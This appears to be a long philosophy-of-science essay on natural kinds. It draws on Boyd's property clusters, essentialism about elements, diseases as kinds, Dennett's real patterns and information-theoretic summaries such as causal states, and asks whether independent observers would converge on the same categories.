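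A common cause has a recognisable effect on what an observer can predict. Suppose that half the pellets in a tray are silver and the rest are other pale metals. One quick test checks whether a pellet tarnishes in sulphur fumes, and another checks whether it melts ice quickly. Each test is positive for nine in ten of the silver pellets and one in ten of the others, and the two tests' errors are independent. These figures are invented and match those for the two biased coins in the bag.

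The arithmetic is therefore the same too. If a pellet tarnishes, the chance that it is silver rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance that it will pass the ice test rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Once an assayer has established that the pellet is silver, the tarnishing makes no further difference, so being silver screens off each result from the other. In terms of mutual information, the tarnish test gives an observer about 0.32 bits about the ice test if she doesn't know what the metal is, and none if she does. (A later section uses this condition, under the name of mediation, to ask when two observers' summaries must agree.)

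Two traits are not enough to show a common cause, because tarnishing might itself affect how fast a pellet melts ice. A third trait helps. If all three depend on the metal in the same way, each raises the chance of any other to 0.82. If instead the first trait affects the second and the second affects the third, with each link equally strong, the first raises the chance of the third only to about 0.70 (0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18). Two people who measured different traits of silver could therefore both find signs of a single underlying cause, if each measured enough traits.

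These probabilities still don't determine which property is the essence. The number of electrons in a neutral atom and the frequency of Moseley's X-rays both vary exactly with the number of protons, so either would screen off the test results just as well. Essentialists choose the number of protons because it explains the other properties. That choice is reasonable, but two observers who agree on every prediction about silver could still disagree about which property is its essence.

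Strangers could also disagree about how silver might have been different. Mallozzi believes that silver could have melted at a different temperature if the laws of nature had been different. She opposes the philosopher Crawford Elder, who held that a metal with a different melting point would not have been silver, even if its atoms had 47 protons. Nobody's expectations about actual silver depend on who is right, so strangers could share the concept for every practical purpose without settling this question.

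### Isotopes, water and jade

The main test for a super-explanatory property is that once an observer knows a thing has it, the thing's other properties should no longer help to predict one another. D. H. Mellor, an early critic of Kripke and Putnam, argued in 1977 that the usual candidates for essences fail because either some members of the kind lack the property or its special status comes from our theories and not from the world.

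Isotopes are the obvious difficulty for treating each element as a kind united by its number of protons. Natural silver is a nearly even mixture of atoms with 60 neutrons and atoms with 62. Mallozzi replies that the number of neutrons has only a slight influence on chemical behaviour, and for silver she is right. Hydrogen is a harder case. Its isotope deuterium has one neutron as well as one proton, so a deuterium atom has about twice the mass of an ordinary hydrogen atom. Water made with deuterium freezes at 3.8 degrees Celsius, and mammals die if it replaces about half the water in their bodies. Chemical bonds to deuterium can also break several times more slowly than bonds to ordinary hydrogen.

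Neutrons matter even more outside chemistry. Carbon with six neutrons is stable, while carbon with eight is radioactive and lets archaeologists date old wood. So an archaeologist who knows that an atom is carbon can still learn from its mass whether it will decay.

An essentialist can treat isotopes as narrower kinds within each element. But physicists also have reason to group atoms of different elements by their total number of protons and neutrons. Potassium-40, for example, decays into calcium-40 or argon-40, and all three have a total of 40. This group includes only some potassium atoms, along with atoms of other elements, so the group and the element overlap but neither contains the other. One suggested criterion for natural kinds, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if two kinds overlap, one must lie inside the other. Either this group is not a kind or the suggestion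 is wrong. I would not expect a nuclear physicist and a chemist who had never met to rely on the same groups, although each could easily learn the other's.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, atomic number is enough to tell any element from the others, but philosophers dispute whether microscopic structure does the same for more complex substances. Composition alone is not enough to identify a compound. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom per molecule. Because these atoms are joined in a different order, ethanol is a liquid that boils at 78 degrees Celsius, while dimethyl ether is a gas at room temperature.

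Even "water is H₂O" is a simplification, because some of water's properties depend on how its molecules interact. A single H₂O molecule has no boiling point and conducts no electricity. The molecules in a glass of water constantly form and break weak bonds with their neighbours, which is why water boils at a high temperature for a substance with such light molecules. At any moment, about two molecules in a billion have split into positive and negative ions, which let pure water conduct a little electricity.

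Mallozzi regards this as a minor issue, since whatever structure does the explaining can serve as the essence. She quotes the philosopher Michael Devitt, who called such talk of H₂O "a philosopher's hand wave toward the scientific facts". There is good reason to agree with them, because enough H₂O molecules together at room temperature will form the bonds and the ions on their own. But then the essence of liquid water is something that a great many molecules do together, and it has no boundary as sharp as the one between 17 protons and 18. No natural fact settles how much salt or deuterium a glass of water can contain before it stops being a glass of water.

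Jade clearly fails the test. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that stones sold as jade were either nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium, or jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Both are tough and take a fine polish, so a carver can treat them alike. But jadeite is denser, so someone who knows that a stone is jade can still learn from its density whether it contains much sodium. Once she knows that it is jadeite, she can learn far less about its composition from its density. The category was still useful to carvers, and another community of carvers might well have formed it too, because both minerals suit the same tools and tastes.

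### Chang's alternative chemistry

The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang argued in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) that chemists could have kept some categories they gave up, and would have benefited from doing so. His main example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought was released when things burn or metals rust. They thought metals are alike because all of them are rich in phlogiston, unlike their rusts. Antoine Lavoisier, who replaced phlogiston with oxygen, had no comparable explanation. He also believed that all acids contain oxygen, which is false of hydrochloric acid, and he listed heat among the elements. Chang thinks the evidence did not compel chemists to drop the old system when they did, and that work on phlogiston might have led them sooner to chemical energy and the role of electricity.

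Chemists were also slow to settle the formula of water. Water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. This ratio fits HO if an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom, and H₂O if it weighs sixteen times as much. John Dalton proposed HO in the early nineteenth century, and for about fifty years afterward chemists did successful research with each formula.

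A realist can reply that the two formulas for water did not stay equally well supported. Chemists came to prefer H₂O because it fitted the volumes in which gases combine and growing research on organic compounds, and physicists later measured the masses of the atoms directly. The realist can add that phlogiston seems most plausible where it resembles something in modern science. Chemists now say that a metal loses electrons when it rusts, and they explain the shine and conductivity of metals by electrons that move freely through them. The realist expects that phlogiston chemists would have found electrons by another route if they had carried on, and perhaps called them phlogiston.

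This reply is persuasive about where chemistry would have ended up, but nobody can rerun the history to check it. Chang can fairly object to judging the abandoned programme by how much of our own chemistry it would have reached. He has a strong case that the evidence of the 1790s allowed more than one set of categories, but a much weaker one against the elements as chemists now define them, because no abandoned system offers an alternative to nuclear charge that explains as much.

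Chemists use more than one set of categories where a single property does not explain everything. They define an acid either as a substance that gives up protons or, following the American chemist Gilbert Lewis, as one that accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride has no hydrogen, and so no proton to give up, but it readily accepts electrons, which makes it an acid only by Lewis's definition. Chemists use whichever definition suits the reaction they are studying.

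## Kinds united by clusters of properties

Biologists and doctors rely on many categories whose members share no single underlying property comparable to nuclear charge in chemical elements. Horses resemble one another in anatomy, diet and behaviour, but a foal born with three legs is still a horse. Richard Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argued that such categories can be natural kinds, provided that something in the world makes their members' properties tend to occur together. If he was right, two people who had never met could identify the same kind without having to find an essence.

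### Why species have no essence

As Khalidi points out, biologists do not think that each species has its own genetic sequence that could serve as its essence. Offspring differ genetically from their parents, and evolution by natural selection depends on those differences. Even if every living horse shared a gene that no other animal has, a foal could be born without it because of a mutation, and we would still classify the foal as a horse.

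Some essentialists instead hold that an animal is a horse because it descends from horses. Descent is a relation to other animals, so these philosophers have given up the idea that a thing's essence must lie inside it. They also need to say where a species begins, since the first horses descended from animals that were not horses. Others, such as Brian Ellis, still require an inner essence and conclude that species are not natural kinds. This position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why a vet who has dissected a few horses knows where to find the liver in the next one.

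### Boyd's homeostatic property clusters

Boyd named his theory of homeostatic property clusters after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady. In this theory, the properties of a kind often occur together, though a member may lack some of them. They occur together either because some of the properties make the others more likely or because an underlying mechanism maintains them all. A category that follows such a cluster supports induction because the causes that produced the pattern in past cases are probably at work in the next one too.

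Species were Boyd's main example, and he listed several mechanisms that keep their members alike in a later essay, which Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, quotes:

- Interbreeding spreads genes through a population, while barriers to breeding with other populations keep their genes out.
- Members face similar conditions, so natural selection favours similar traits in them.
- Genes that work well only in combination, and the limited ways in which an embryo can develop, restrict how far a member can depart from the rest.
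- Animals change their own surroundings in ways that affect selection, as beavers do when they build dams.

Other philosophers put more weight on shared descent. Ruth Millikan, for example, thinks horses are alike because reproduction makes each foal a rough copy of its parents.

Scientists have to discover which properties and mechanisms matter for a given kind, and how much each matters. Some individuals will be neither clearly inside the kind nor clearly outside it, and Boyd thought an accurate definition should leave these cases unsettled. New species, for example, arise through populations intermediate between the old species and the new one, so a biologist who drew a sharp line through them would hide the process she was trying to explain.

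Boyd was answering Ian Hacking, who thought that people, not nature, decide which things belong together when no property is common to them all. Boyd agreed that people could put together a cluster by convention. But if a zoologist stopped counting hooves among the typical properties of horses, hooves would be just as common among animals with the other properties. A set of causes unites the cluster, and those causes do not depend on her decision.

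This account does not solve Goodman's riddle. Boyd thought that judgements about which generalisations to project always rest on earlier theories, which people learned from experience and may have to revise. Two communities with very different theories could therefore study the same animals and at first project different categories.

### Accommodation between practices and causes

Boyd called the fit between people's categories and the causal structure of the world "accommodation". He reasoned that people can use a category successfully in prediction or explanation only if it has this fit, as "phosphorus" does and "phosphorus or sandwiches" does not.

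How much the world, rather than convention, determines a definition depends on what people use it for. Boyd expected the definition of "gene" to contain very little convention, because biologists use it to explain inheritance. He expected the definition of "fish fork" to be largely arbitrary. Being legally married in New York State falls in between. The law requires consent, which matters in psychological explanations of what people do, but it also has conventional rules about who counts as a properly ordained member of the clergy.

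It is not obvious whether this makes Boyd a realist about kinds. He pointed out in 1991 that realists and empiricists can both say that useful categories fit the causal structure of the world. Empiricists who follow David Hume take that structure to consist of regular patterns in what happens, while realists think that something further produces the patterns. In his last paper on the subject, from 2021, Boyd called natural kinds "mind-dependent social constructions" (quoted by Khalidi). He meant that a kind is natural because a human practice matches causes that exist independently of it. Because the match depends on those causes as well as on the practice, people cannot create it just by deciding that it exists.

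On the definition of realism used here, Boyd seems to be a realist about whether a category suits a given practice, because no mind determines that. He is less of a realist about which categories are natural apart from any practice. So if strangers want to predict the same things, the same causes will push them towards similar categories. Strangers with different aims could sort things differently even if their categories suited those aims perfectly.

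### Mechanisms, stability and causal networks

If the boundaries of kinds follow the boundaries of mechanisms, someone has to decide where a mechanism ends. The philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver argued in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" into such decisions. For example, a surgeon might leave the nerves that adjust the heartbeat out of the mechanism that pumps blood, while someone who studies how the body responds to fear would include them.

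Deciding when two mechanisms are of the same kind can be just as hard. Sex depends mainly on chromosomes in humans but on egg temperature in many reptiles. An investigator who classifies by these mechanisms will put female humans and female turtles in different kinds, while one who classifies by egg production will put them together. Craver also saw a regress. If the cells in two people's livers form one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains their properties, we then need to know what makes the two mechanisms the same kind. If the answer appeals to further mechanisms, the same question arises about those.

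Slater avoids these problems by dropping the requirement of a mechanism. He argues that a mechanism is not enough to keep a cluster together. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at a steady temperature only if it has power and good wiring. He also thinks that a cluster can hold together without a mechanism. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look so similar that biologists at first thought them physically identical, but they are separate species that do not interbreed, so interbreeding can't be what keeps the two species alike. They have a common ancestor, and Slater suggests that they may have stayed alike because little has happened to make them differ.

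He requires what he calls cliquish stability instead of mechanisms. A property cluster is stable in this sense if a thing that has several of the properties probably has most of the rest, and this would remain true if conditions changed in any of the ways that matter to the inquiry. Similarly, if a group of friends usually go out together, someone who sees three of them at a shopping centre can expect to find the others there. Individual members of the kind don't have to keep the properties for long. A caterpillar soon becomes a moth or butterfly, but an animal that has some of the properties of caterpillars today very probably has the others too.

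Which changes in conditions matter depends on the field of study. Slater uses an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, in which anthropologists believe that people of wholly Native American descent have blood type O or A. If this is true, it is an accident of which people crossed from Siberia thousands of years ago, and different weather during the crossing might have changed it. An emergency doctor can ignore that possibility because nothing she might do for a patient would affect it, but a historian of migration can't. A cluster may therefore be stable enough to be a kind for medicine but not for another field.

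Slater's version covers more cases than Boyd's, but it explains less about why the patterns hold. Someone who knows only that certain properties have occurred together will often struggle to judge whether they still would in a new environment, and finding the cause is usually the best way to tell. Slater accepts that finding a mechanism can help scientists judge stability, and denies only that a kind must have one.

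Khalidi requires causal connections among a kind's properties, but not a mechanism. He develops Craver's suggestion that properties can be causally connected in many ways, such as one property causing several others, or several forming a chain or a loop. On his view, kinds are nodes in causal networks. In a diagram with a dot for each property and an arrow for each causal influence, a kind would be a dot, or a small group of dots, with arrows leading to many others, in a pattern that recurs across the world. The number of protons in an atom is such a node, although an atom has no working parts like those of a cell. A common ancestor can also be part of the network, so Khalidi can count species as kinds.

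Critics have called this theory both too narrow and too generous. It does not fully explain the most basic particles, because nobody knows of anything that causes an electron's mass, charge and spin to occur together. Khalidi replies that those three properties still cause the electron's other behaviour. The charge of generosity arises because the theory allows a kind to consist of one property that regularly causes just one other. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce accepted such kinds, whereas Mill required an inexhaustible number of shared properties. Khalidi agrees with Peirce and expects such kinds to be rare.

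Under Khalidi's theory, people still have to make some of the decisions that Craver worried about, such as how many arrows make a node important and how exactly a network must recur. Magnus, in *Epistemic categories and causal kinds*, adds that one kind may have more associated properties while another has stronger links that hold in a wider range of conditions, so there may be no fact about which is more natural overall. He prefers to say that something is a natural kind for a particular domain of inquiry. Khalidi's theory is compatible with both this view and the view that being a kind does not depend on the domain.

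### Diseases as a test case

Medicine is a good test of whether mechanisms are needed, because patients with the same disease can have very different symptoms. Chloé de Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) that anyone who takes diseases to be natural kinds should accept Boyd's stronger claim that mechanisms unite them. She agrees with earlier writers that each disease has a super-explanatory property, but identifies it with the process that sustains the disease throughout its course. Smoking can lead to lung cancer in one person and heart disease in another, so it can't be what makes either disease the disease it is. In lung cancer, the sustaining process is the uncontrolled division of lung cells.

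De Canson's main example is multiple sclerosis. Immune cells attack myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and attract other immune cells that destroy more of it. The damage impairs nerve signals. It can cause vision loss if it affects the optic nerve, and bladder problems if it affects the nerves that control the internal organs. The same process explains why brain scans show lesions, why drugs that dampen the immune system help, and why disability tends to increase with time. One process thus accounts for a loose cluster of properties, even though patients may have few symptoms in common. De Canson grants that nobody yet understands how it produces fatigue, which many patients find the worst symptom.

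Some conditions seem to be states rather than mechanisms. A person with an iron deficiency, for example, has too little iron. De Canson replies that slightly low iron often causes no symptoms and is then not a disease. In iron deficiency anaemia, the shortage reduces the production of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, so tissues receive too little oxygen. That process explains the breathlessness and fatigue, and why a blood transfusion can help.

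Injuries are harder for her to account for. A broken bone seems to explain the pain and the X-ray image without any further process. She answers that doctors do not call a fracture a disease, so it is not a counterexample to her claim about diseases. This answer defends her claim, but not the wider idea that useful medical categories need mechanisms. Doctors can predict a great deal about fractures, and either Slater's account or Khalidi's would allow fractures to form a kind.

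De Canson also responds to Craver's worry about where a mechanism begins and ends. The mechanism of multiple sclerosis might begin when immune cells bind to myelin or with whatever triggers the binding, and it might end with the impaired signals or with the bladder's response to them. She points to existing theories about which parts belong to a mechanism, and counts it as progress that philosophers of medicine can now draw on them. This is fair, but she leaves the choice between these boundaries to others.

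De Canson has a better answer to the question of how finely to divide mechanisms. In relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis, the body repairs some of the myelin, and symptoms partly recede between attacks. In the primary-progressive form, this repair never happens. She thinks no fact settles whether these are two diseases or two types of one, and observes that doctors switch between the two descriptions depending on their purpose. But nobody can count multiple sclerosis and heart disease as a single disease, because no single mechanism underlies just those two conditions. Two medical traditions might therefore divide multiple sclerosis more or less finely, but the finer categories would fit inside the broader ones.

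Psychiatric categories may not nest so neatly, since depression and anxiety overlap heavily. De Canson allows that the real kinds might differ from both. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011) takes a more tolerant view and compares disorders to species, with some typical members and others at the margins. On that view, two psychiatrists could agree about typical patients but disagree about many of the people they see.

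### Properties that inform only jointly

The philosopher Manolo Martínez, in *Synergic Kinds*, thinks that Boyd and Slater both overlook part of what makes categories useful. Their clusters consist of properties that tend to occur together, and the information such properties carry partly overlaps, which information theorists call redundancy. In the example of the tray of metal pellets, each of the two tests on its own removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty about whether a pellet is silver, but the two together remove only about 0.74 bits. Without any overlap they would remove 1.06 bits, which is more than the 1 bit of uncertainty the assayer started with.

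Properties can also be informative together when neither is informative alone, which Martínez calls synergy. Imagine a staircase lamp with a switch at each end of the stairs, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. If we write 1 for "up" or "on" and 0 for "down" or "off", the switches are two fair bits and the lamp is their exclusive-or:

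| Lower switch (X) | Upper switch (Y) | Lamp (Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees that the lower switch is up learns nothing about the lamp, which is still as likely to be on as off. The same goes for the upper switch. But someone who sees both switches knows for certain whether the lamp is on. In symbols,

I(X;Z) = 0, I(Y;Z) = 0, but I(X,Y;Z) = 1 bit.

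Martínez's formal definition of synergy needs a small correction. He compares how much information two properties give about the whole world, separately and jointly, but he counts the two properties as part of that world. Each property then gives exactly as much information as its own entropy. Since two separate entropies never add up to less than the joint entropy, no pair of properties could be synergic. The definition works if we instead measure the information the two properties give about a third property, as in the lamp example.

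Martínez finds synergy in genetics, where the effect of one gene often depends on which version of another gene is present. The shape of a fruit fly's wing depends on such interactions, so a geneticist who studied one gene at a time could miss much of what can be learned from the genes together. He also uses synergy to explain species whose members come in very different forms. The male triplewart seadevil, a deep-sea fish, lacks the female's fully formed digestive system. Ereshefsky and Matthen had argued in *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* (2005) that a theory based on similarities between individuals can't account for such stable differences.

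Boyd answered by adding conditional properties to the cluster, such as "if male and in the first molt, P", which males and females can both have. Every male seadevil, for example, would have the property of having a complete digestive system if female. Martínez objects that such properties add nothing to our predictions, because we still have to find out a particular fish's sex and then look up what goes with it. He prefers to describe the species as having one set of properties common to both sexes, a second typical of males and a third typical of females. A fish with the common set and the female set will usually lack the male set.

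Martínez proposes to replace Boyd's requirement that the properties occur together with a weaker one. He requires that, in an important number of cases, however the properties are split into two groups, each group carries some information about the other. This admits the switches and the lamp. It would also admit the combined properties of swans and lakes, since swans are often found near water, so his other conditions on kinds would have to exclude a great deal. The lamp example also seems to show a law connecting three things rather than a group of similar things. Fruit fly wings are a more convincing kind, but they also have plenty of ordinary shared properties. His examples show that scientists need joint information to understand many kinds, but they give less reason to think that a kind could consist of joint information alone.

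### Inquirers who notice different traits

Ordinary clusters let strangers start from different properties and still reach the same group. Suppose an island has two species of finch in equal numbers. Each of many traits appears in nine out of ten birds of one species and one out of ten of the other, and the traits vary independently within each species. If one visitor sorts the birds only by song and another only by bill shape, they will agree on about 82 per cent of them, as with the two pellet tests.

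Suppose that each visitor uses three traits, none of which the other has noticed, and assigns each bird to the species that most of those traits suggest. Each visitor will misplace 2.8 per cent of the birds, and the two will agree on nearly 95 per cent. With nine traits each, they will agree on 99.8 per cent. Nobody needs to tell them that there are two species, because each visitor can see that the traits on her own list tend to go together. If they later compare notes, each will find that her groups predict the traits on the other's list.

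Synergy does not help in this way. Someone who records only the lower switch and the lamp will find no connection between them, and neither will someone who records only the upper switch and the lamp. Each observer has to record both switches and the lamp to find a pattern they can agree on.

Even ordinary clusters may have no gaps between them. Greenish warblers live in a ring of forests around the Tibetan Plateau, and their songs and plumage change gradually from one population to the next. Where the two ends of the ring meet in Siberia, the birds differ noticeably and rarely interbreed. Two ornithologists who knew all this could still disagree about where to divide the ring, or whether to divide it at all.

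Clusters can also cut across one another. In 1758 the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus listed the brown female mallard and the green-headed drake as two species, a mistake that naturalists could correct by watching the birds breed. But a drake does share many properties with the males of other species, such as producing sperm, so someone studying reproduction has good reason to group him with stallions rather than with female mallards. Similarly, a cancer specialist who wants to know which treatments will work groups lung tumours together, including those in people who never smoked. A health official who wants to know how many deaths a tobacco tax would prevent will group smokers' lung cancer with their heart disease.

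## Summaries that drop detail and keep predictions

The cancer specialist and the health official group patients differently, but both ignore most of what distinguishes one patient from another. They can do so because those details would hardly change their predictions. We can therefore also examine how far the world determines our concepts by asking which details an observer can drop without predicting any worse, and whether a different observer could drop the same ones.

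### Real patterns

Dennett (1991) proposed in *Real Patterns* that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them completely. His example was a set of six pictures, each a grid of 900 black and white dots. A program printed the same five black bars in every picture and then changed some of the dots at random, from 1 per cent in the clearest picture to 50 per cent in the one where nobody can see any bars.

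Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits for any picture. The alternative is to describe the bars, which might take a few dozen bits, and then specify the exceptions. With an efficient code, the exceptions take roughly this many bits:

| Dots changed | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Each figure is 900 times the entropy of a coin with the same odds. By Dennett's standard, every picture except the last contains a real pattern. In the last one, the random changes have wiped out the bars, so mentioning the bars only makes the description longer.

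Dennett argued that we can't give every picture a short name, such as "F", because the naming system would have to cover every possible picture of 900 dots. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so most of the names would be about as long as the listing. In any one language, fewer than one picture in 500 has a description that saves ten bits or more, so finding a short description is informative.

Dennett thought a pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it. In his example, people easily see bars in an image made of dots because human vision is good at detecting edges. If the same data were printed as letters and digits, one character for every four dots, the bars would be very hard to spot. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss. So two observers could each find real patterns in the same data but have none in common.

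Even observers who notice the same things may settle on different patterns. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones relies on the bars alone and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but his calculations are much harder. Both make money, and Dennett saw no need to call either of them mistaken.

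*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) expresses this trade-off as a choice of the model M that gives the smallest value of

L(D|M) + λL(M).

Here L(M) is the length of the model, L(D|M) is the length of the data D for someone who already has the model, and λ is the weight placed on simplicity. Over 900 dots, Jones needs about 823 bits for his exceptions and Brown about 258. Brown's model is therefore better if it takes fewer than 565 more bits to state than Jones's when λ is 1, or fewer than about 190 more when λ is 3. People who have to teach their models to others have a reason to prefer short ones, and so may agree more than isolated observers would.

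Dennett was mainly interested in beliefs, and drew a more radical conclusion about them. Two observers might interpret a woman's beliefs and desires differently, yet both might usually predict what she does. When one expects her to order steak and the other lobster, at least one is wrong, but each treats his own mistakes as noise. Dennett held that there may be no further fact about which interpretation is right. But a third observer could use both. If each is right nine times in ten and their errors are independent, then on yes-or-no questions the third observer can be nearly 99 per cent confident when they agree, and will know not to bet when they disagree. The two interpretations would then be parts of a fuller summary, though using it would take twice the work.

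### Gliders and stricter standards

Patterns can also be things that move and interact. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is on or off, and all the squares update together at each tick of a clock. A square with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it goes off. The rule doesn't involve movement, but an arrangement of five "on" squares called a glider reappears every four ticks, one square further along a diagonal.

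To find where a glider will be after 400 ticks, someone can apply the rule 400 times to every square in the area, or work out that the glider will have moved 100 squares diagonally, provided that nothing gets in its way. Dennett accepted such provisos because the shortcut saves an enormous amount of effort. Players have used streams of gliders as signals in designs for general-purpose computers. If one of these computers were playing chess, anyone who realised this could often predict what it would do by looking for good moves.

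Two players of Conway's Game of Life who had never met would probably both come to recognise gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Most of a random starting arrangement soon settles into shapes that stay still or blink. After that, gliders are the main way one region affects a distant one, so anyone who wants to predict distant effects has to keep track of them.

Dennett's standard also admits patterns that nobody would want to track. A record of fair coin tosses may begin with thirty heads, which gives it a shorter description but doesn't help predict the next toss. James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter standard in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They required a real pattern to be projectible from some physically possible point of view, which need not be a human one. The pattern must also carry information about something that an observer at that point of view could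 not track without it. The thirty heads fail the first requirement. A supposed object made up of two gliders in separate games fails the second, because an observer can predict everything about the pair by following each glider separately.

Dennett knew that a precisely defined concept can still be useless for prediction. He compared an object's centre of gravity with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he had ever lost. Both points are well defined, but only the centre of gravity helps predict how something will move.

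Some critics object that any set of data can be divided into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways, so if one pattern is real, all of them are. Ladyman and Ross can answer that most of these patterns will fail when new data arrive. But they then need an account of which patterns are projectible before the new data are in. Millhouse (2021) proposed also requiring that a short program be enough to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. This would exclude an interpretation that used a long, arbitrary list to match each successive state of a rock to a move in a chess game.

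### How much the language matters

All these standards measure the length of a description or a program, and length depends on the language. The mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin studied the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. If K_U(x) is that length for a string x in a programming language U, then for any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that

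|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof is that putting a translator in front of a short program in V turns it into a program in U. The translator has the same length for every string, so it always adds the same number of bits.

This is reassuring when there are a lot of data. Suppose that the translator takes 1,000 bits. For a strip of a million dots with the same bars and 1 per cent of the dots changed, the short description saves about 919,000 bits, so speakers of both languages will find the pattern. For a picture of 900 dots, it saves only about 800 bits. The translator could cancel that saving, and the bars might then have no short description in the other language. The difference between "green" and "grue" may be only about twenty bits, which is also much smaller than such a constant. The theorem puts no upper limit on c, which can be arbitrarily large if the languages are different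 enough.

Two observers who want the shortest description may also fail to find it, because no program can calculate K for every string. The digits of pi, for example, pass the usual tests for randomness, although a short program produces them. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, added that K requires exact reproduction, including the noise, and applies to a single string. They preferred to ask how well a summary predicts a whole class of sequences.

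### Judging a summary by its predictions

Suppose that X stands for all the details an observer could record and Y for what she wants to predict. She calculates a summary T from X. The summary keeps everything relevant to her predictions if

I(T;Y) = I(X;Y),

or in other words if T screens off X from Y. This test measures uncertainty about Y and does not depend on how many words it takes to describe T.

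In the example of the bag of two coins with opposite nine-to-one biases, the odds that the drawn coin favours heads are 9^(*h* − *t*) to 1 after *h* heads and *t* tails. An observer can therefore forget the order of the tosses, and even how many there were, as long as she remembers how far heads are ahead. Two heads in two tosses support the same predictions as six heads in ten. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, but only eleven possible values of the difference. She can't simplify further without losing predictive information, because each value leads to a different prediction.

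Observers with little memory may accept some loss in return for a shorter summary. (The information bottleneck, which a later section explains, is one way of making that trade.)

### What observers choose and what the dynamics determine

Physicists describe a litre of gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, not by the positions and speeds of its molecules. A macrostate is the set of all molecular arrangements with the same values of the chosen quantities. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that the entropy of a gas measures how little an observer knows about its molecules, which suggests that macrostates depend on the observer. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, objected that an ice cube does not melt because someone loses knowledge of it. They also noted that physicists can describe the same fluid by its overall temperature or by the temperature at each point. Both descriptions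 work, so the fluid alone does not determine which one to use.

They concluded that macrostates depend both on observers and on the world. An observer chooses what to measure, but those measurements may not be enough to predict later ones. Suppose she records only the position of a particle moving at constant speed. Knowing that it is now at the 10-metre mark does not tell her where it will be in a second. If she remembers that it was at 8 metres a second ago, she can predict that it will be at 12 metres. She needs either an earlier position or the velocity, and once she has the present position and velocity, knowing more of the past doesn't improve her prediction.

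A set of states is Markovian if, given the present state, earlier states provide no further information about later ones. According to Shalizi and Moore, for any choice of measurements there is one least detailed set of states that predicts future measurements as well as the whole history of measurements does. These states are also Markovian. Once the observer has chosen what to measure, the way the system changes over time determines the states.

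Sometimes a physicist has to add a variable. A piece of iron's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it experienced earlier. She can keep a record of those fields or measure the iron's present magnetisation, and either method gives the same states. In other cases she has to drop a distinction. Some liquid crystals consist of rod-shaped molecules that are the same when turned end to end. If she records which way each region "points", she will find that the choice between two opposite directions is pure chance, so she loses nothing by treating them as one.

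Observers with different instruments can arrive at the same macrostates. For a fixed number of molecules of an ideal gas, pressure and volume divide the molecular arrangements exactly as temperature and entropy do, so two laboratories using different pairs would sort the gas identically. But observers who want to predict different things may need different macrostates. Someone predicting the currents in a pan of water needs the temperature at each point, which is far more detail than someone predicting only the average temperature needs.

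Shalizi and Moore also compared how efficiently different descriptions predict their own future. In a cubic centimetre of argon held at fixed temperature and pressure, the total energy fluctuates slightly. Specifying that energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of them, or 87 per cent, are still informative about its value a millisecond later. Specifying the state of every molecule takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them are still informative after a nanosecond. Shalizi and Moore call a coarser description emergent if it predicts itself more efficiently than the finer one, as the energy does here. But they found nothing in the dynamics that favours one choice of what to predict over another.

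### Grouping pasts that have the same future

The proof behind these claims comes from Shalizi and Crutchfield. They considered a series of observations and divided it at the present into a past and a future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

past₁ ~ past₂ if and only if P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂).

"Causal" has a weak meaning here, since the definition requires only that one thing regularly follows another.

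Take a source that produces 0s and 1s at random, except that a 0 always follows a 1. After a 0, either symbol is equally likely. *The Elusive Present* (2015) uses this example under the name of the golden mean process, because the number of permitted sequences grows in the golden ratio, about 1.618, with each added symbol. There are 144 permitted sequences of ten symbols, but for predicting what comes next they fall into just two groups:

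| Causal state | Last symbol | Chance that 0 is next | Chance that 1 is next | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The shares follow from the rule. The source can enter state B only from state A, and it does so half the time. State B is therefore half as common as state A, which gives 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy of the causal state is

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits,

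and this is the average amount that an observer has to remember about the past.

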